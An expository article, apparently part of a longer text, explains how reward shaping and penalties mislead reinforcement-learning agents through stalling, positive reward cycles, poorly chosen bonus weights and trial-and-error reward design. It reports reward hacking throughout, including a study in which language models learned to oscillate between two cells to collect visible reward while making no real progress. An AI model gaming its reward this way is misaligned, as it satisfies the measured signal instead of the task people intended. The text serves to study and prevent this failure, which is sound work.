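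The negative reward made agents hurry. In one test, Jena and colleagues fixed D at 0.5, so that every move received the same penalty and the reward contained no information about the expert. The agents still learned to complete the simpler puzzles, where reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. When an episode could also end in failure, for instance by opening the wrong door, agents trained with the negative reward settled on poor policies. Each result is an average of only three runs, but the results are consistent with the arithmetic. Jena and colleagues' solution was a reward that is positive for moves that look like the expert's and negative for the rest.

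A recent experiment with a simulated robot arm may be another example. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), the arm has to reach a target without hitting pillars. In early runs a collision ended the episode, and without an extra safety reward the arm ended up colliding 100% of the time. The published settings give a penalty of 0.05 for each step and 0.2 for a collision. If the early runs used the same figures, the penalty for hitting a pillar equaled that for four extra steps, so an arm that had not learned to reach the target could lose less reward by colliding than by continuing. The paper describes the result as a failure to learn and doesn't establish the cause. In later runs the arm could pass through the pillars, with a penalty of 0.2 for every step inside one, so a collision no longer ended the episode.

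An agent can also avoid further penalties by running out of time, if the timeout ends the episode. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* prevents this by letting an episode end only at the goal. If the agent hasn't reached the goal after 100 steps, it starts again, keeps the penalties it has accumulated, and receives a further penalty of 20. With a penalty of 1 per step, an agent that times out three times and then reaches the goal in 25 steps has a return of −385.

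Penalties can also make an agent stall. The walking robot in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) receives its main reward for being at the target when the episode ends, and it receives penalties throughout, which are larger when it walks. Arriving early doesn't end the penalties, and discounting makes later ones count for less, so the robot does better to wait and set off late. To counter this, its designers added a small penalty for waiting while far from the target.

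## How agents earn bonuses by repeating a loop

An agent that earns a bonus for every second it is upright only has to stay upright to keep earning it. Many bonuses reward a change, such as moving closer to the goal or picking up a key, and the agent must undo the change before it can earn the bonus again. If it loses less reward by undoing the change than it gains from the bonus, it can keep gaining reward by repeating a *positive reward cycle*, a sequence of moves that returns the agent to its starting state with a net gain in reward.

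The bicycle's designers created a loop by rewarding progress toward the goal without penalizing movement away from it. Rewarding an event that the agent can reverse has the same effect. If a robot earns a bonus whenever it picks up a key, and can put the key down without a penalty, it can spend the whole episode picking up the same key and putting it down again.

The boundary between cycles and accumulation is blurry. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward for progress *loop-neutral* if every sequence that ends where it began, including standing still, earns exactly zero. By that standard, a bonus for every second upright is a one-step cycle. The distinction is still useful because the repairs differ, as with the two versions of the bicycle story. Smaller bonuses can prevent accumulation, while a cycle calls for a penalty for undoing progress.

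### A loop of four moves

Klassen illustrates the bicycle agent's mistake with a small example. Every move loses 1 point, each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose the agent loops by making two moves toward the goal and two moves back. Each forward move earns a net 2 points and each backward move loses 1, so a lap earns 2. Without discounting, 50 laps earn as much as reaching the goal, and an agent with unlimited time can earn any amount.

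With discounting, repeating the loop forever is worth

(2 + 2γ − γ² − γ³)/(1 − γ⁴).

The numerator is the value of one lap, and the denominator accounts for the later laps, each starting four steps after the last. The result is about 52 at γ = 0.99 and about 502 at γ = 0.999. An agent one move from a goal worth 100 should therefore take the goal reward at γ = 0.99 but keep circling at γ = 0.999. The two options are worth the same at a γ of about 0.995.

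Subtracting 3 for each backward move would turn the lap's gain of 2 into a loss of 4. Without discounting, cutting the bonus below 2 would also make the lap a net loss, but only because every move carries a penalty of 1. If moves had no penalty, any positive bonus would leave a loop with a net gain.

The agent would earn more, however, by heading toward the goal before it starts circling. On a long road, it would earn a net 2 on every move toward the goal, compared with an average of 0.5 in the loop. At γ = 0.999, it would do best to travel almost all the way to the goal and start circling there. A bicycle also earns its progress bonus faster by riding straight toward a distant goal. A full circle includes progress toward the goal equal to the circle's diameter, but the bicycle rides π times that distance, so it earns the bonus at about a third of the rate.

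Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle circled its starting point. If its bonus was proportional to progress, it would have earned more by riding toward the goal first, so circling was a poor policy even under the reward that encouraged it. An agent can get stuck in a loop that earns more than anything else it has tried, even when an untried policy would earn more.

### Vibration as a very short loop

The shortest loop in which an agent undoes something has two moves, one away and one back. The soccer player's vibration was probably a loop of this kind. If each new touch of the ball earns c and the touches come every k steps, starting now, their total value is

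c + γᵏc + γ²ᵏc + … = c/(1 − γᵏ).

With a bonus of c = 1 per touch and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, touching the ball every 2 steps earns a discounted total of about 50, while touching it every 20 steps earns about 5.5. Dribbling requires letting the ball roll between touches, so a player that dribbles better may earn less. Training favors touching the ball as often as the robot's body or the simulator allows.

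A reward for scoring would have to be very large to compensate. Suppose the player that touches the ball every 20 steps also scores every 500 steps, and play continues after each goal. In 500 steps, it touches the ball 25 times while the vibrating player touches it 250 times, so without discounting, a goal would have to earn more than 225 to make scoring worthwhile. At γ = 0.99, it would have to earn almost 6,800, because the first goal is 500 steps away and the touches start immediately.

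Positive reward cycles do less harm when the task itself is to keep going. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this kind of bonus on the cart-pole problem, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. The agent earned a bonus for pushing toward the side the pole was leaning. This did less harm than the one-sided bonus on their grid, because an agent that repeats the loop forever also keeps the pole up forever. But a pole held exactly upright would earn no bonus, so the agent had an incentive to keep it rocking.

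### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than directly for progress around the course. OpenAI trained an agent on the score, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced.

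The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

The game reversed each hit by bringing the target back, so the boat didn't have to undo anything, but it did have to wait. That probably explains why it drove in a large circle instead of vibrating like the soccer player, since a tighter circle would have brought it back too early. OpenAI doesn't report the points per target, the time targets took to reappear or the discount factor, so readers can't work out the loop's arithmetic from its account.

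The targets in CoastRunners had the same effect as a badly designed shaping reward. They lie along the route, so a player who races normally will hit many of them, but a player can also hit them repeatedly without racing. The example is not strictly a case of reward shaping, because OpenAI used the game's built-in score without adding a bonus.

### The same loop on eight cells

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reduces the CoastRunners problem to a square track of eight cells around a wall. Every move subtracts 1 from the agent's reward. Four of the cells contain arrows, and the agent gains 3 whenever it enters one of them in the clockwise direction. A score hidden from the agent measures its clockwise movement minus its counterclockwise movement.

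A full lap takes eight moves and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. Stepping off an arrow cell and back onto it takes two moves and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point. Both earn half a point per move, so an agent maximizing the visible reward has no reason to prefer racing to rocking back and forth. Only the hidden score differs, because rocking back and forth makes no net progress around the track.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of this track with a limit of 50 steps. In one episode, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two cells from about step 36, even though it wrote in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploit, but their prompt described neither the aim nor the reward, so the model may have been lost. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps with no more information and averaged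 a hidden score of 48 out of 50.

Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments are better evidence. They trained smaller models on the visible reward, and these models converged on the back-and-forth loop. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached a visible reward of about 22, with a hidden score near zero. Before training, they had scored poorly on both measures, so they evidently learned the loop from the reward.

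Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure of exploration, since the models settled on the loop before ever trying a lap. That explains why they found the loop first, but better exploration might not have helped. Laps and rocking back and forth each earn at most 25 in visible reward over 50 steps, so a model that discovered the lap would have gained almost nothing by switching.

### The kangaroo on the bottom floor

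*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem in the Atari game Kangaroo. A mother kangaroo starts on the bottom floor and has to climb to the top, where monkeys hold her joey captive. Agents earned more in total by punching monkeys than by climbing, so they tended to stay on the bottom floor and fight, achieving relatively high scores without completing the level.

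As in CoastRunners, the agents were maximizing the game's own score. They had found a true cycle only if new monkeys keep arriving, which Delfosse and colleagues don't discuss. New monkeys probably do keep arriving, because a fixed number would give the kangaroo a reason to delay the climb but not to abandon it.

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the behavior by adding a shaping reward. They describe it as based on the distance between the kangaroo and the joey, but their published code rewards movement along the route. On the lowest floor, the agent earns reward for moving right and loses the same amount for moving left. These directions switch with each floor above. The agent also earns a fifth as much per pixel for moving up and loses that amount for moving down. Pacing back and forth on one floor therefore earns nothing, apart from the effect of discounting.

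With this reward, the agents completed the level. It made climbing more attractive but left the original loop in place, since the agents could still earn points by punching monkeys. The new reward therefore had to be large enough to outweigh those points.

The new reward could also create a loop on a different map. Suppose two ladders connected the lowest floor to the one above. The kangaroo could walk right to the second ladder, climb it, walk left to the first ladder and climb down. The vertical rewards would cancel, but the agent would have earned rewards for walking in both directions and could start again. Penalizing retreat removes loops only if the agent can't get back to where it started without incurring the penalty.

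Delfosse and colleagues had a different problem in another game, Skiing, in which the player has to pass between pairs of flags. They first rewarded the agent according to its position relative to the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them, where it could keep accumulating reward without moving. They fixed this by adding a reward for speed.

### When the agent has to retreat

The kangaroo has to zigzag, so on some floors the correct route leads away from the side she must eventually reach. A bonus based on straight-line distance to the joey could penalize her for taking that route. The same problem arises whenever an agent has to go around a wall, back out of a dead end or fetch a tool before reaching the goal.

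Without discounting, penalizing moves away from the goal doesn't change which complete route is best. An agent that has to go around a wall loses some bonus on the way out and regains it on the way back, so every route from the start to the goal earns the same total bonus. But early in training, when the bonus is supposed to guide the agent, it can steer it the wrong way. The agent's first moves in the right direction all lose reward, while standing against the wall loses nothing, and the agent must get well around the wall before it earns the loss back.

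With discounting, the penalty for moving away can also change the best policy. Suppose a robot stands against a long wall with the goal five cells away on the other side. To reach it, the robot must move 100 cells farther away, come back 100 cells on the other side, and then cover the last five. The goal reward is 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the designer adds 0.01 for each cell the robot moves closer and subtracts 0.01 for each cell it moves farther away.

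| Part of the trip | Discounted reward |
|---|---|
| 100 moves away from the goal | −0.63 |
| 100 moves back toward it | +0.23 |
| Last five moves | +0.01 |
| Goal reward | +0.13 |
| Total | −0.27 |

Staying against the wall earns 0, so the robot does better to stay there. Without the bonus, the trip would have been worth 0.13 and the robot would have gone. The penalties are matched by equal rewards, but those rewards come 100 steps later, when they count for only 37% as much. Potential-based shaping corrects for this delay and so preserves the best policy, although Parr points out that a badly chosen potential can still slow learning and waste exploration.

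Removing the penalty would let the robot go around the wall without losing reward, but it would also bring back the bicycle's loop. A designer can make a narrow exception, as the designers of the dribbling robot did when they waived the penalty for falling behind a ball that was rolling toward the goal. This works only for detours the designer has foreseen.

Another option is to let the agent retreat without penalty but reward it only once for each place. The agent in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) had to travel through a city to within 100 meters of its goal. Between 200 and 100 meters away, it earned an early reward that rose from zero to the full goal reward. To stop the agent from collecting these rewards around the goal, its designers gave them only once at each location, and only when it was getting closer to the goal.

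Under that rule, the agent earns nothing for going back over the same ground and isn't penalized for a detour. But it can earn more by taking a route that passes through more locations. Passing through locations 180, 150 and 120 meters from the goal earns 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.5 times the goal reward, before discounting. Adding stops at 165 and 135 meters raises that to 2.5 times. The paper acknowledges that a longer path could earn slightly more than a shorter one, and it reports results using only the rewards for reaching the destination.

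The designer can avoid the conflict between blocking loops and permitting detours by measuring progress along paths that the robot can actually take. The robot's first step around the wall then counts as progress, and the designer can safely penalize steps in the other direction. The kangaroo's reward approximates this measure by switching direction on each floor. However, the designer has to know the route, or at least its general shape, before the agent has learned it.

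Sometimes knowing the stages of a task is enough to design a bonus. In another of Klassen's examples, an agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The designer estimates the cost of walking directly to the goal, and each flag raises the agent's measure of progress by a fifth of that amount. The agent can walk away from the goal to fetch the next flag without losing any bonus, and it can't earn the same flag's bonus twice because it never puts a flag down. But between flags it gets no guidance and has to explore to find the next one.

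## Why choosing reward sizes by hand is fragile

If an agent gets too much reward for stalling, looping or taking a detour, the obvious remedy is a smaller bonus. The designer multiplies the shaping reward F by a number w, the *bonus weight*, and trains the agent on R + wF. The agent neglects the goal to collect bonuses if w is too large, and learns hardly any faster than it would without a bonus if w is too small. Any good weight lies in between, and it can change when the designer changes a setting that seems unrelated to the bonus.

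### The largest safe weight

Suppose the agent chooses among a finite number of policies. Write J(π) for the expected goal reward of a policy, as before, and B(π) for its expected bonus before weighting. Let π* be the policy with the highest J. It remains the best policy under the combined reward as long as, for every other policy π,

J(π*) + wB(π*) ≥ J(π) + wB(π).

A policy that collects no more bonus than π* can't overtake it at any positive weight. One that collects more will overtake it once w is large enough, so the largest safe weight is

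the minimum of (J(π*) − J(π)) / (B(π) − B(π*))

over all policies that collect more bonus than π*. The top of the fraction is the goal reward the agent loses by switching from π* to π, and the bottom is the bonus it gains. If several policies tie for the highest J, π* should be the one among them that collects the most bonus.

The robot on the 10 by 10 grid earned 0.84 in goal reward and 0.2 in bonuses on the direct route, or 0.37 and 1.0 on the route of 100 moves. Switching to the long route loses 0.47 in goal reward and gains 0.8 in bonuses, so any bonus weight below about 0.59 is safe. If the grid also has a loop that never reaches the goal but collects bonuses worth 5.0, switching to the loop loses 0.84 and gains 4.8, which lowers the limit to 0.175. A designer who knew about the long route but overlooked the loop might choose a weight of 0.5, and the robot would follow the loop instead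 of going to the goal.

Checking every policy is infeasible even on this grid, because four actions in each of 99 cells give about 4 × 10⁵⁹ deterministic policies. The designer also needs to know J(π*), the return of the best policy, but usually trains an agent because nobody knows what the best policy is.

The smallest useful weight is harder to determine because it depends on the learning algorithm and the training budget. If two actions differ by b in average reward and the rewards have standard deviation σ, a learner needs roughly (σ/b)² samples to tell them apart. Cutting the bonus to a tenth therefore multiplies the number of samples needed by about a hundred, unless the noise comes from the bonus and shrinks with it. A bonus small enough to be safe may be too small for the learner to detect in the time available.

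### How the largest safe weight moves

The table shows the largest safe weight in a simple case. The goal reward is 100, the bonus is 1 per step before weighting, and the agent either goes straight to the goal or stalls for the whole episode. Each later row changes one thing from the first row.

| Training set-up | Largest safe weight |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, no time limit, no risk | 1.00 |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.10 |
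| Time steps half as long, same discounting per second | 0.50 |
| Episode ends 100 steps after the direct route would have finished | 1.58 |
| The last move before the goal fails half the time and ends the episode | 0.50 |
| Stalling also collects a second bonus of the same size | 0.50 for each |

The first two rows come from rearranging the accumulation inequality. The time step matters because a designer who runs the controller twice as often also gives the bonus twice as often. Leaving γ at 0.99 would keep the safe weight at 1.00, but the agent would look only half as many seconds ahead.

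A time limit raises the safe weight in the table because stalling then collects fewer bonuses, but this helps only if the agent can't take longer and still reach the goal. If it can, each step of delay reduces the goal reward by 1% and earns one more bonus, and the safe weight falls back to 1.00.

The safe weight rises during training because the agent becomes less likely to fail at the last move with practice. The weight is 0.10 for a beginner that fails there nine times in ten and 1.00 for an expert that never does.

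With several bonuses, testing each one separately isn't enough. In the table's example, two bonuses with weights of 0.9 would each pass alone but fail together, because an agent that stalls would collect both. Dividing each separately safe weight by the number of bonuses always gives a safe combination, because the total bonus gained by switching behavior is then the average of amounts that were each too small to make switching worthwhile. But with ten bonuses, each would have only a tenth of its original strength, which may be too weak to guide the agent.

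### Why a smaller weight can still mislead

A safe weight keeps the best policy ranked first, but it can still reverse the order of the others. At a weight of 0.1, the robot's direct route is worth 0.86, the loop 0.50 and the long route 0.47. An agent that has found only the long route and the loop will switch to the loop and stop reaching the goal. To keep all three in the right order, the weight has to be below about 0.09.

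In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when optimizing one reward function can never make an agent do worse on another. They call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank any pair of policies in opposite orders. A tie under one of them doesn't count. Their main theorem shows that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return, in which case the agent can't learn anything from it.

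The reason is that choosing at random between two policies can give any average return between theirs. Suppose the robot tosses a biased coin at the start, takes the direct route 43% of the time and otherwise goes round the loop. On average it earns about 0.36 in goal reward, slightly less than the 0.37 of the long route, but 2.9 in bonuses instead of 1.0. A weight of 0.01 on the bonuses is enough to give the coin-tossing policy the higher total. Raising the probability toward 44% makes the loss of goal reward almost zero, so an even smaller weight is enough. Skalse and colleagues prove the result for agents that choose at random separately in each state, which is harder because the returns are no longer simple averages of this kind.

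For a shaping reward, the theorem means that no positive weight, however small, can keep every policy in the right order unless the bonus never changes the ranking at any weight. A bonus with the same total for every policy would qualify, and potential-based shaping is designed to have that property. Considering only good policies doesn't help, because Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem also applies to the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the optimum, and to the set of policies that are nearly but not fully deterministic.

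With a finite set of policies, such as those that never choose at random, useful unhackable pairs always exist, but changing a single value can make a pair hackable. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot gets 1 point for each room it cleans, while the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. With these values, the robot never prefers a set of rooms that is worth less to the owner. If the kitchen is worth 3 to the owner, it does, because it prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, to cleaning the kitchen alone.

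Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem sets a very strict standard. It treats a tiny error in ranking two nearly equal policies the same as a disastrous one, and training may never reach the policies that the rewards rank wrongly. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing a hand-made substitute reward led to hacking in five of nine settings, so the problem is common but not inevitable.

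*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a more forgiving definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a reward that correlates with the true one is hackable if its optimal policy earns less true reward than a reference policy does. If the reference robot already took 100 moves to cross the grid, a bonus that kept it on that route would pass this test, though it would fail one based on what the robot could have earned. A designer who wants to improve an existing controller may find the weaker standard more useful, since it at least rules out doing worse than that controller.

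### Telling a wrong reward from a stuck learner

When a trained agent misses the goal, the designer has to decide whether to change the bonus or train the agent better. One test is to take a policy that reaches the goal and calculate its return under R + wF, with the same discount factor and rules for ending episodes as in training. The policy can be a short script, a recording of a person or an agent trained another way.

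If the learned policy has a higher return than the goal-reaching policy, the reward is wrong, because it favors behavior that misses the goal. The robot's long route at a weight of 1 is an example. If the goal-reaching policy has the higher return, the learner is stuck on a policy that is worse under its own reward. The reward could still be wrong, because a third policy that never reaches the goal might score higher than both, and a better learner would find it. Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle probably had both problems, since its reward favored loops but riding toward the goal before circling would have earned more.

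Wang and colleagues could have run this test on the agent that walked in circles in DoorKey by scoring a successful agent under the reward that favored circling. They had such agents, since the ones they trained on hand-made bonuses solved the same puzzle every time.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests a similar test for a single flaw in otherwise good behavior. The designer takes a recorded run, changes it just enough to remove the flaw, and compares the two returns. If the flawed run scores higher, the reward probably encourages the flaw. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the comparison to many runs by measuring how closely a reward function ranks them the way a person does. It warns that this measure is unreliable if people's stated preferences don't reflect their real ones.

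A designer can also test a reward by deliberately writing a bad policy and checking how it scores. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied simulated humanoids trained to walk and crawl. Nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the training algorithm was the cause, the researchers scripted one policy that hopped facing backward and another that rocked in place. Both scored about as well as the learned policies, so the problem was the reward.

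Wang and colleagues' automatic check for reward flooding looks for a high average reward with few successes. It needs no second policy and takes little compute, but its assumptions can fail badly. They applied it to simulated running and hopping tasks that had no definition of success, so the success rate was always zero. The average reward was around 2,000, far above the cutoff of 0.5. The check therefore flagged reward flooding in every round, and in response the language model removed bonuses that had been helping.

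Wang and colleagues replaced the alarm on these tasks with one triggered by falling or stagnant returns. That stopped the false alarms, but the agents did not clearly improve. On the hopping task, training longer on the standard reward worked much better than either version, so the false alarms were not the main obstacle there.

A separate alarm flags bonuses as too weak when the success rate is below 10% and the average reward is below 0.1. In a test with three runs per puzzle, turning it off reduced success on DoorKey-8×8 from 93% to 64%. Both alarms depend on hand-chosen cutoffs. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the best policy unchanged but could trigger the flooding alarm or keep the weakness alarm from going off. When Wang and colleagues raised the flooding cutoff from 0.3 to 1.0, success rose from 80% to 99% on DoorKey-8×8 and fell from 74% to 48% on another puzzle, KeyCorridor.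 These opposite trends may be chance, since each setting had at most five runs and the runs varied widely, but there is no sign of a cutoff that suits both puzzles.

### One bonus at three weights

Wang and colleagues also tested a bonus called *Random Network Distillation*, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. One neural network stays fixed with random settings while another learns to predict its output. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large in new situations and shrinks as they become familiar. They tried three weights for the bonus on two sizes of DoorKey, with ten runs each.

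| Bonus weight | Success on DoorKey-5×5 | Success on DoorKey-8×8 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 99.8% | 2.3% |
| 0.01 | 100.0% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

On the small puzzle, raising the weight tenfold turned complete success into frequent failure, possibly because the bonus accumulates over many steps. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Wang and colleagues used, a steady bonus of more than 0.01 per step outweighs a goal reward of about 1. An unweighted bonus averaging between 0.1 and 1 per step would therefore be safe at a weight of 0.01 and harmful at 0.1. This explanation is a guess, because the paper doesn't report the average and the bonus shrinks during training.

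The small puzzle didn't need a bonus, so success at a weight of 0.01 shows only that the bonus did no harm. None of the three weights provided the help that the large puzzle needed. A weight between those tested might have worked, but the results are also consistent with no weight being both safe and useful. Changing the size of a bonus can't make up for rewarding the wrong thing. In DoorKey, an agent needs to learn what the key is for, and novelty alone doesn't indicate that.

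Bonuses designed for a particular puzzle did better, but the method's success on one puzzle did not predict its success on others. Wang and colleagues' hand-made rewards, whose sizes they had tuned, produced 100% success on DoorKey-8×8 but only 29.2% on KeyCorridor. Agents trained on rewards that a language model had written and revised averaged 86.7% on KeyCorridor, so the puzzle was learnable. On FourRooms, where the agent must navigate several rooms, the hand-made reward reduced success from 27.2% to 17.7%.

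The choice of reward can affect results far more than the random seed does. On DoorKey-8×8, Wang and colleagues trained agents on ten different rewards written by a language model, using the same seed, and the success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points. When they kept one reward and varied the seed ten times, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. The ten rewards differed in more than their sizes, so the comparison shows the effect of reward design in general, not of sizes alone.

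### What happens when experts tune rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. That means training an agent, watching what it does, adjusting the reward and trying again. Booth and colleagues wanted to know whether rewards tuned this way still work when something else changes.

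Booth and colleagues used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its real task is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The designer sets four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They generated 5,196 such reward functions, leaving out some that were obviously wrong, and trained Q-learning agents on each.

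How the rewards ranked against each other depended heavily on the discount factor and the learning rate. Between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. One reward function gave −1 in every state except the one with neither hunger nor thirst, which earned 0.1. Over 2,000 episodes, agents trained on it went about 13,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,000 at 0.8.

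Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Among 107 human-written reward functions, five of the six comparisons between algorithms gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth gave 0.25. Part of the instability comes from the scoring, which adds up performance over all of training and so mixes fast learning with final skill. Still, a designer can't assume that a reward that worked for one algorithm will work for another.

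Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could. They checked the resulting rewards with *value iteration*, which calculates a near-optimal policy directly from the rules of the grid. Because this method doesn't rely on trial and error, a bad result meant the reward was wrong rather than that the agent had failed to learn. 53% of the participants had submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the real task in at least one layout of the grid.

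Distance caused many of the failures. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were correct, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty and 1.0 for being neither. The agent earned more by fetching the food if it was close, but if it was far away, the agent earned more by staying at the water and collecting 0.5 at every step.

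Most participants seem to have made the same mistake. In their comments, 83% described ranking the four states from best to worst and choosing numbers to match, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. A ranking doesn't account for how long the agent can stay in each state, which affects the total reward it can collect and therefore the largest safe weight. Almost all participants added rewards for intermediate states, even though every available algorithm could learn from the real task reward alone.

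Participants also discarded rewards that would have worked better with some algorithms. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. That percentage may exaggerate how often this matters in practice, because testing three algorithms gives three chances to find such a case.

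### Rewards for driving

Knox and colleagues found similar problems in published research on autonomous driving. Of the 19 papers they reviewed, 13 clearly used shaping rewards, such as rewards for staying near the center of the lane, passing other vehicles or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who might step into the road. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers closely, and all eight teams that described their design process had adjusted a weighted sum by trial and error.

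To test the weights, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Anyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate returns, seven gave the car that crashed a higher return. The calculation left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, so the agents may have faced somewhat different incentives. One of the nine was for a racing game, where a crash is less serious.

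A reward function can pass this test and still score driving above staying parked for a car that crashes far too often. Suppose a successful trip earns 100, staying parked earns 0, and a crash halfway earns 50 minus a penalty. With a penalty of 150, a crash earns −100, so a car that crashes on every second trip does as well on average as one that stays parked. The penalty would have to be about a million to move this break-even point to one crash in about 10,000 trips. By this kind of calculation, even the strictest of the nine reward functions had a break-even crash rate about 2,000 times that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

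With a penalty of a million, a beginner that crashes on every second trip will learn to stay parked and never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues point out that the useful penalty rises as the driver improves, and suggest starting with a small one and raising it to its true value during training. The designer must then also choose how fast to raise it. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes it as unresolved how the speed of such changes relates to the stability of learning.

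Other researchers often can't check published reward weights. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, rules for ending an episode and length of time step, all of which affect the largest safe weight. None of the eight that clearly used shaping rewards separated them from the true reward, so readers can't tell how much of the real goal the agent gave up to collect shaping rewards.

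Language models can now do the tuning, but that doesn't remove the difficulty. In the systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares, a model writes a reward function, trains an agent, looks at the results and revises the reward. Further rounds helped less and less, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the revisions mainly adjusted the numbers. Of 30 features that might improve the process, only four clearly did. The results also depend on how well the score guiding the search measures what the designer wants. One simulated robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

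### When hand-tuned rewards work

Hand-tuned shaping has still produced some very strong agents. OpenAI Five, a system that plays the team strategy game Dota 2, beat the world champions in 2019 and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) write in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they chose what to reward once, based on their knowledge of the game, and that this initial choice "worked fairly well" with only minor tweaks. They modeled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping but acknowledge that its guarantees don't apply.

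The bonuses were large relative to the reward for winning. A win earned 5 points, destroying an enemy barracks earned 6, and each unit of gold earned a hero 0.006, so before any adjustment, about 833 units of gold earned as much as a win. Some weights offset others. For example, killing an enemy hero had a weight of −0.6 because the gold and experience from the kill already earned so much.

Two other features of the reward probably helped keep agents from accumulating bonuses. Berner and colleagues subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, so two equally good teams would gain nothing on average by prolonging the game. They also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. After 45 minutes, a typical length for a game, a bonus counted for a tenth of its original value. The researchers did this to stop the late game from dominating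 the learning, but it also made delaying a win less attractive.

To see whether the bonuses were necessary, Berner and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with a reward only for winning or losing. The agent learned much more slowly but still reached a skill rating of 155, well above the 105 or so of a scripted player, though far below the 254 of the version that beat the champions. They also had to extend how far ahead the agent looked from three minutes to an hour. The much faster training is a strong practical argument for shaping, since every month of computing was expensive.

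OpenAI Five worked very well with an unproven set of reward weights, but the team lacked the resources to test many alternatives at full scale, so its success doesn't show how much the weights could have changed before they stopped working. The team also had a clearer and simpler measure of success than many designers of driving rewards, because it could check whether the agent was winning without looking at the bonuses.

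Such large bonuses may have done no obvious harm in Dota 2 because gold buys items that make a hero stronger, so a team that collects more of it is usually more likely to win. In Roller Champions, by contrast, skating high on the walls brings a player no closer to scoring, and a tiny bonus for it was enough to make the players stop trying to score. Under the safe-weight formula, a bonus can be large if the policies that collect the most of it also win, or if they give up a lot of goal reward to collect it.

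## Shaping with a potential function and the limits of its guarantee

A bonus that adds the same amount to every policy's return can't change which policy is best, whatever its weight. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a simple way to construct such bonuses. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state s, usually as a rough estimate of how promising the state is. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is the change in potential, with the new potential discounted by one step:

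F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They proved that a policy is optimal under R + F exactly when it is optimal under R. The potential can be any finite-valued function of the state, even a very bad estimate, but γ must be the agent's own discount factor.

Multiplying F by a weight w gives the same bonus as multiplying Φ by w, so the theorem holds at every weight. The safe-weight formula sets no upper limit here, because no policy collects more bonus than the best policy does.

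### Why the bonuses cancel

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives in s₁, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. The two cancel, and so do the terms for s₂. However long the path, only its two ends remain, and after N steps the total is

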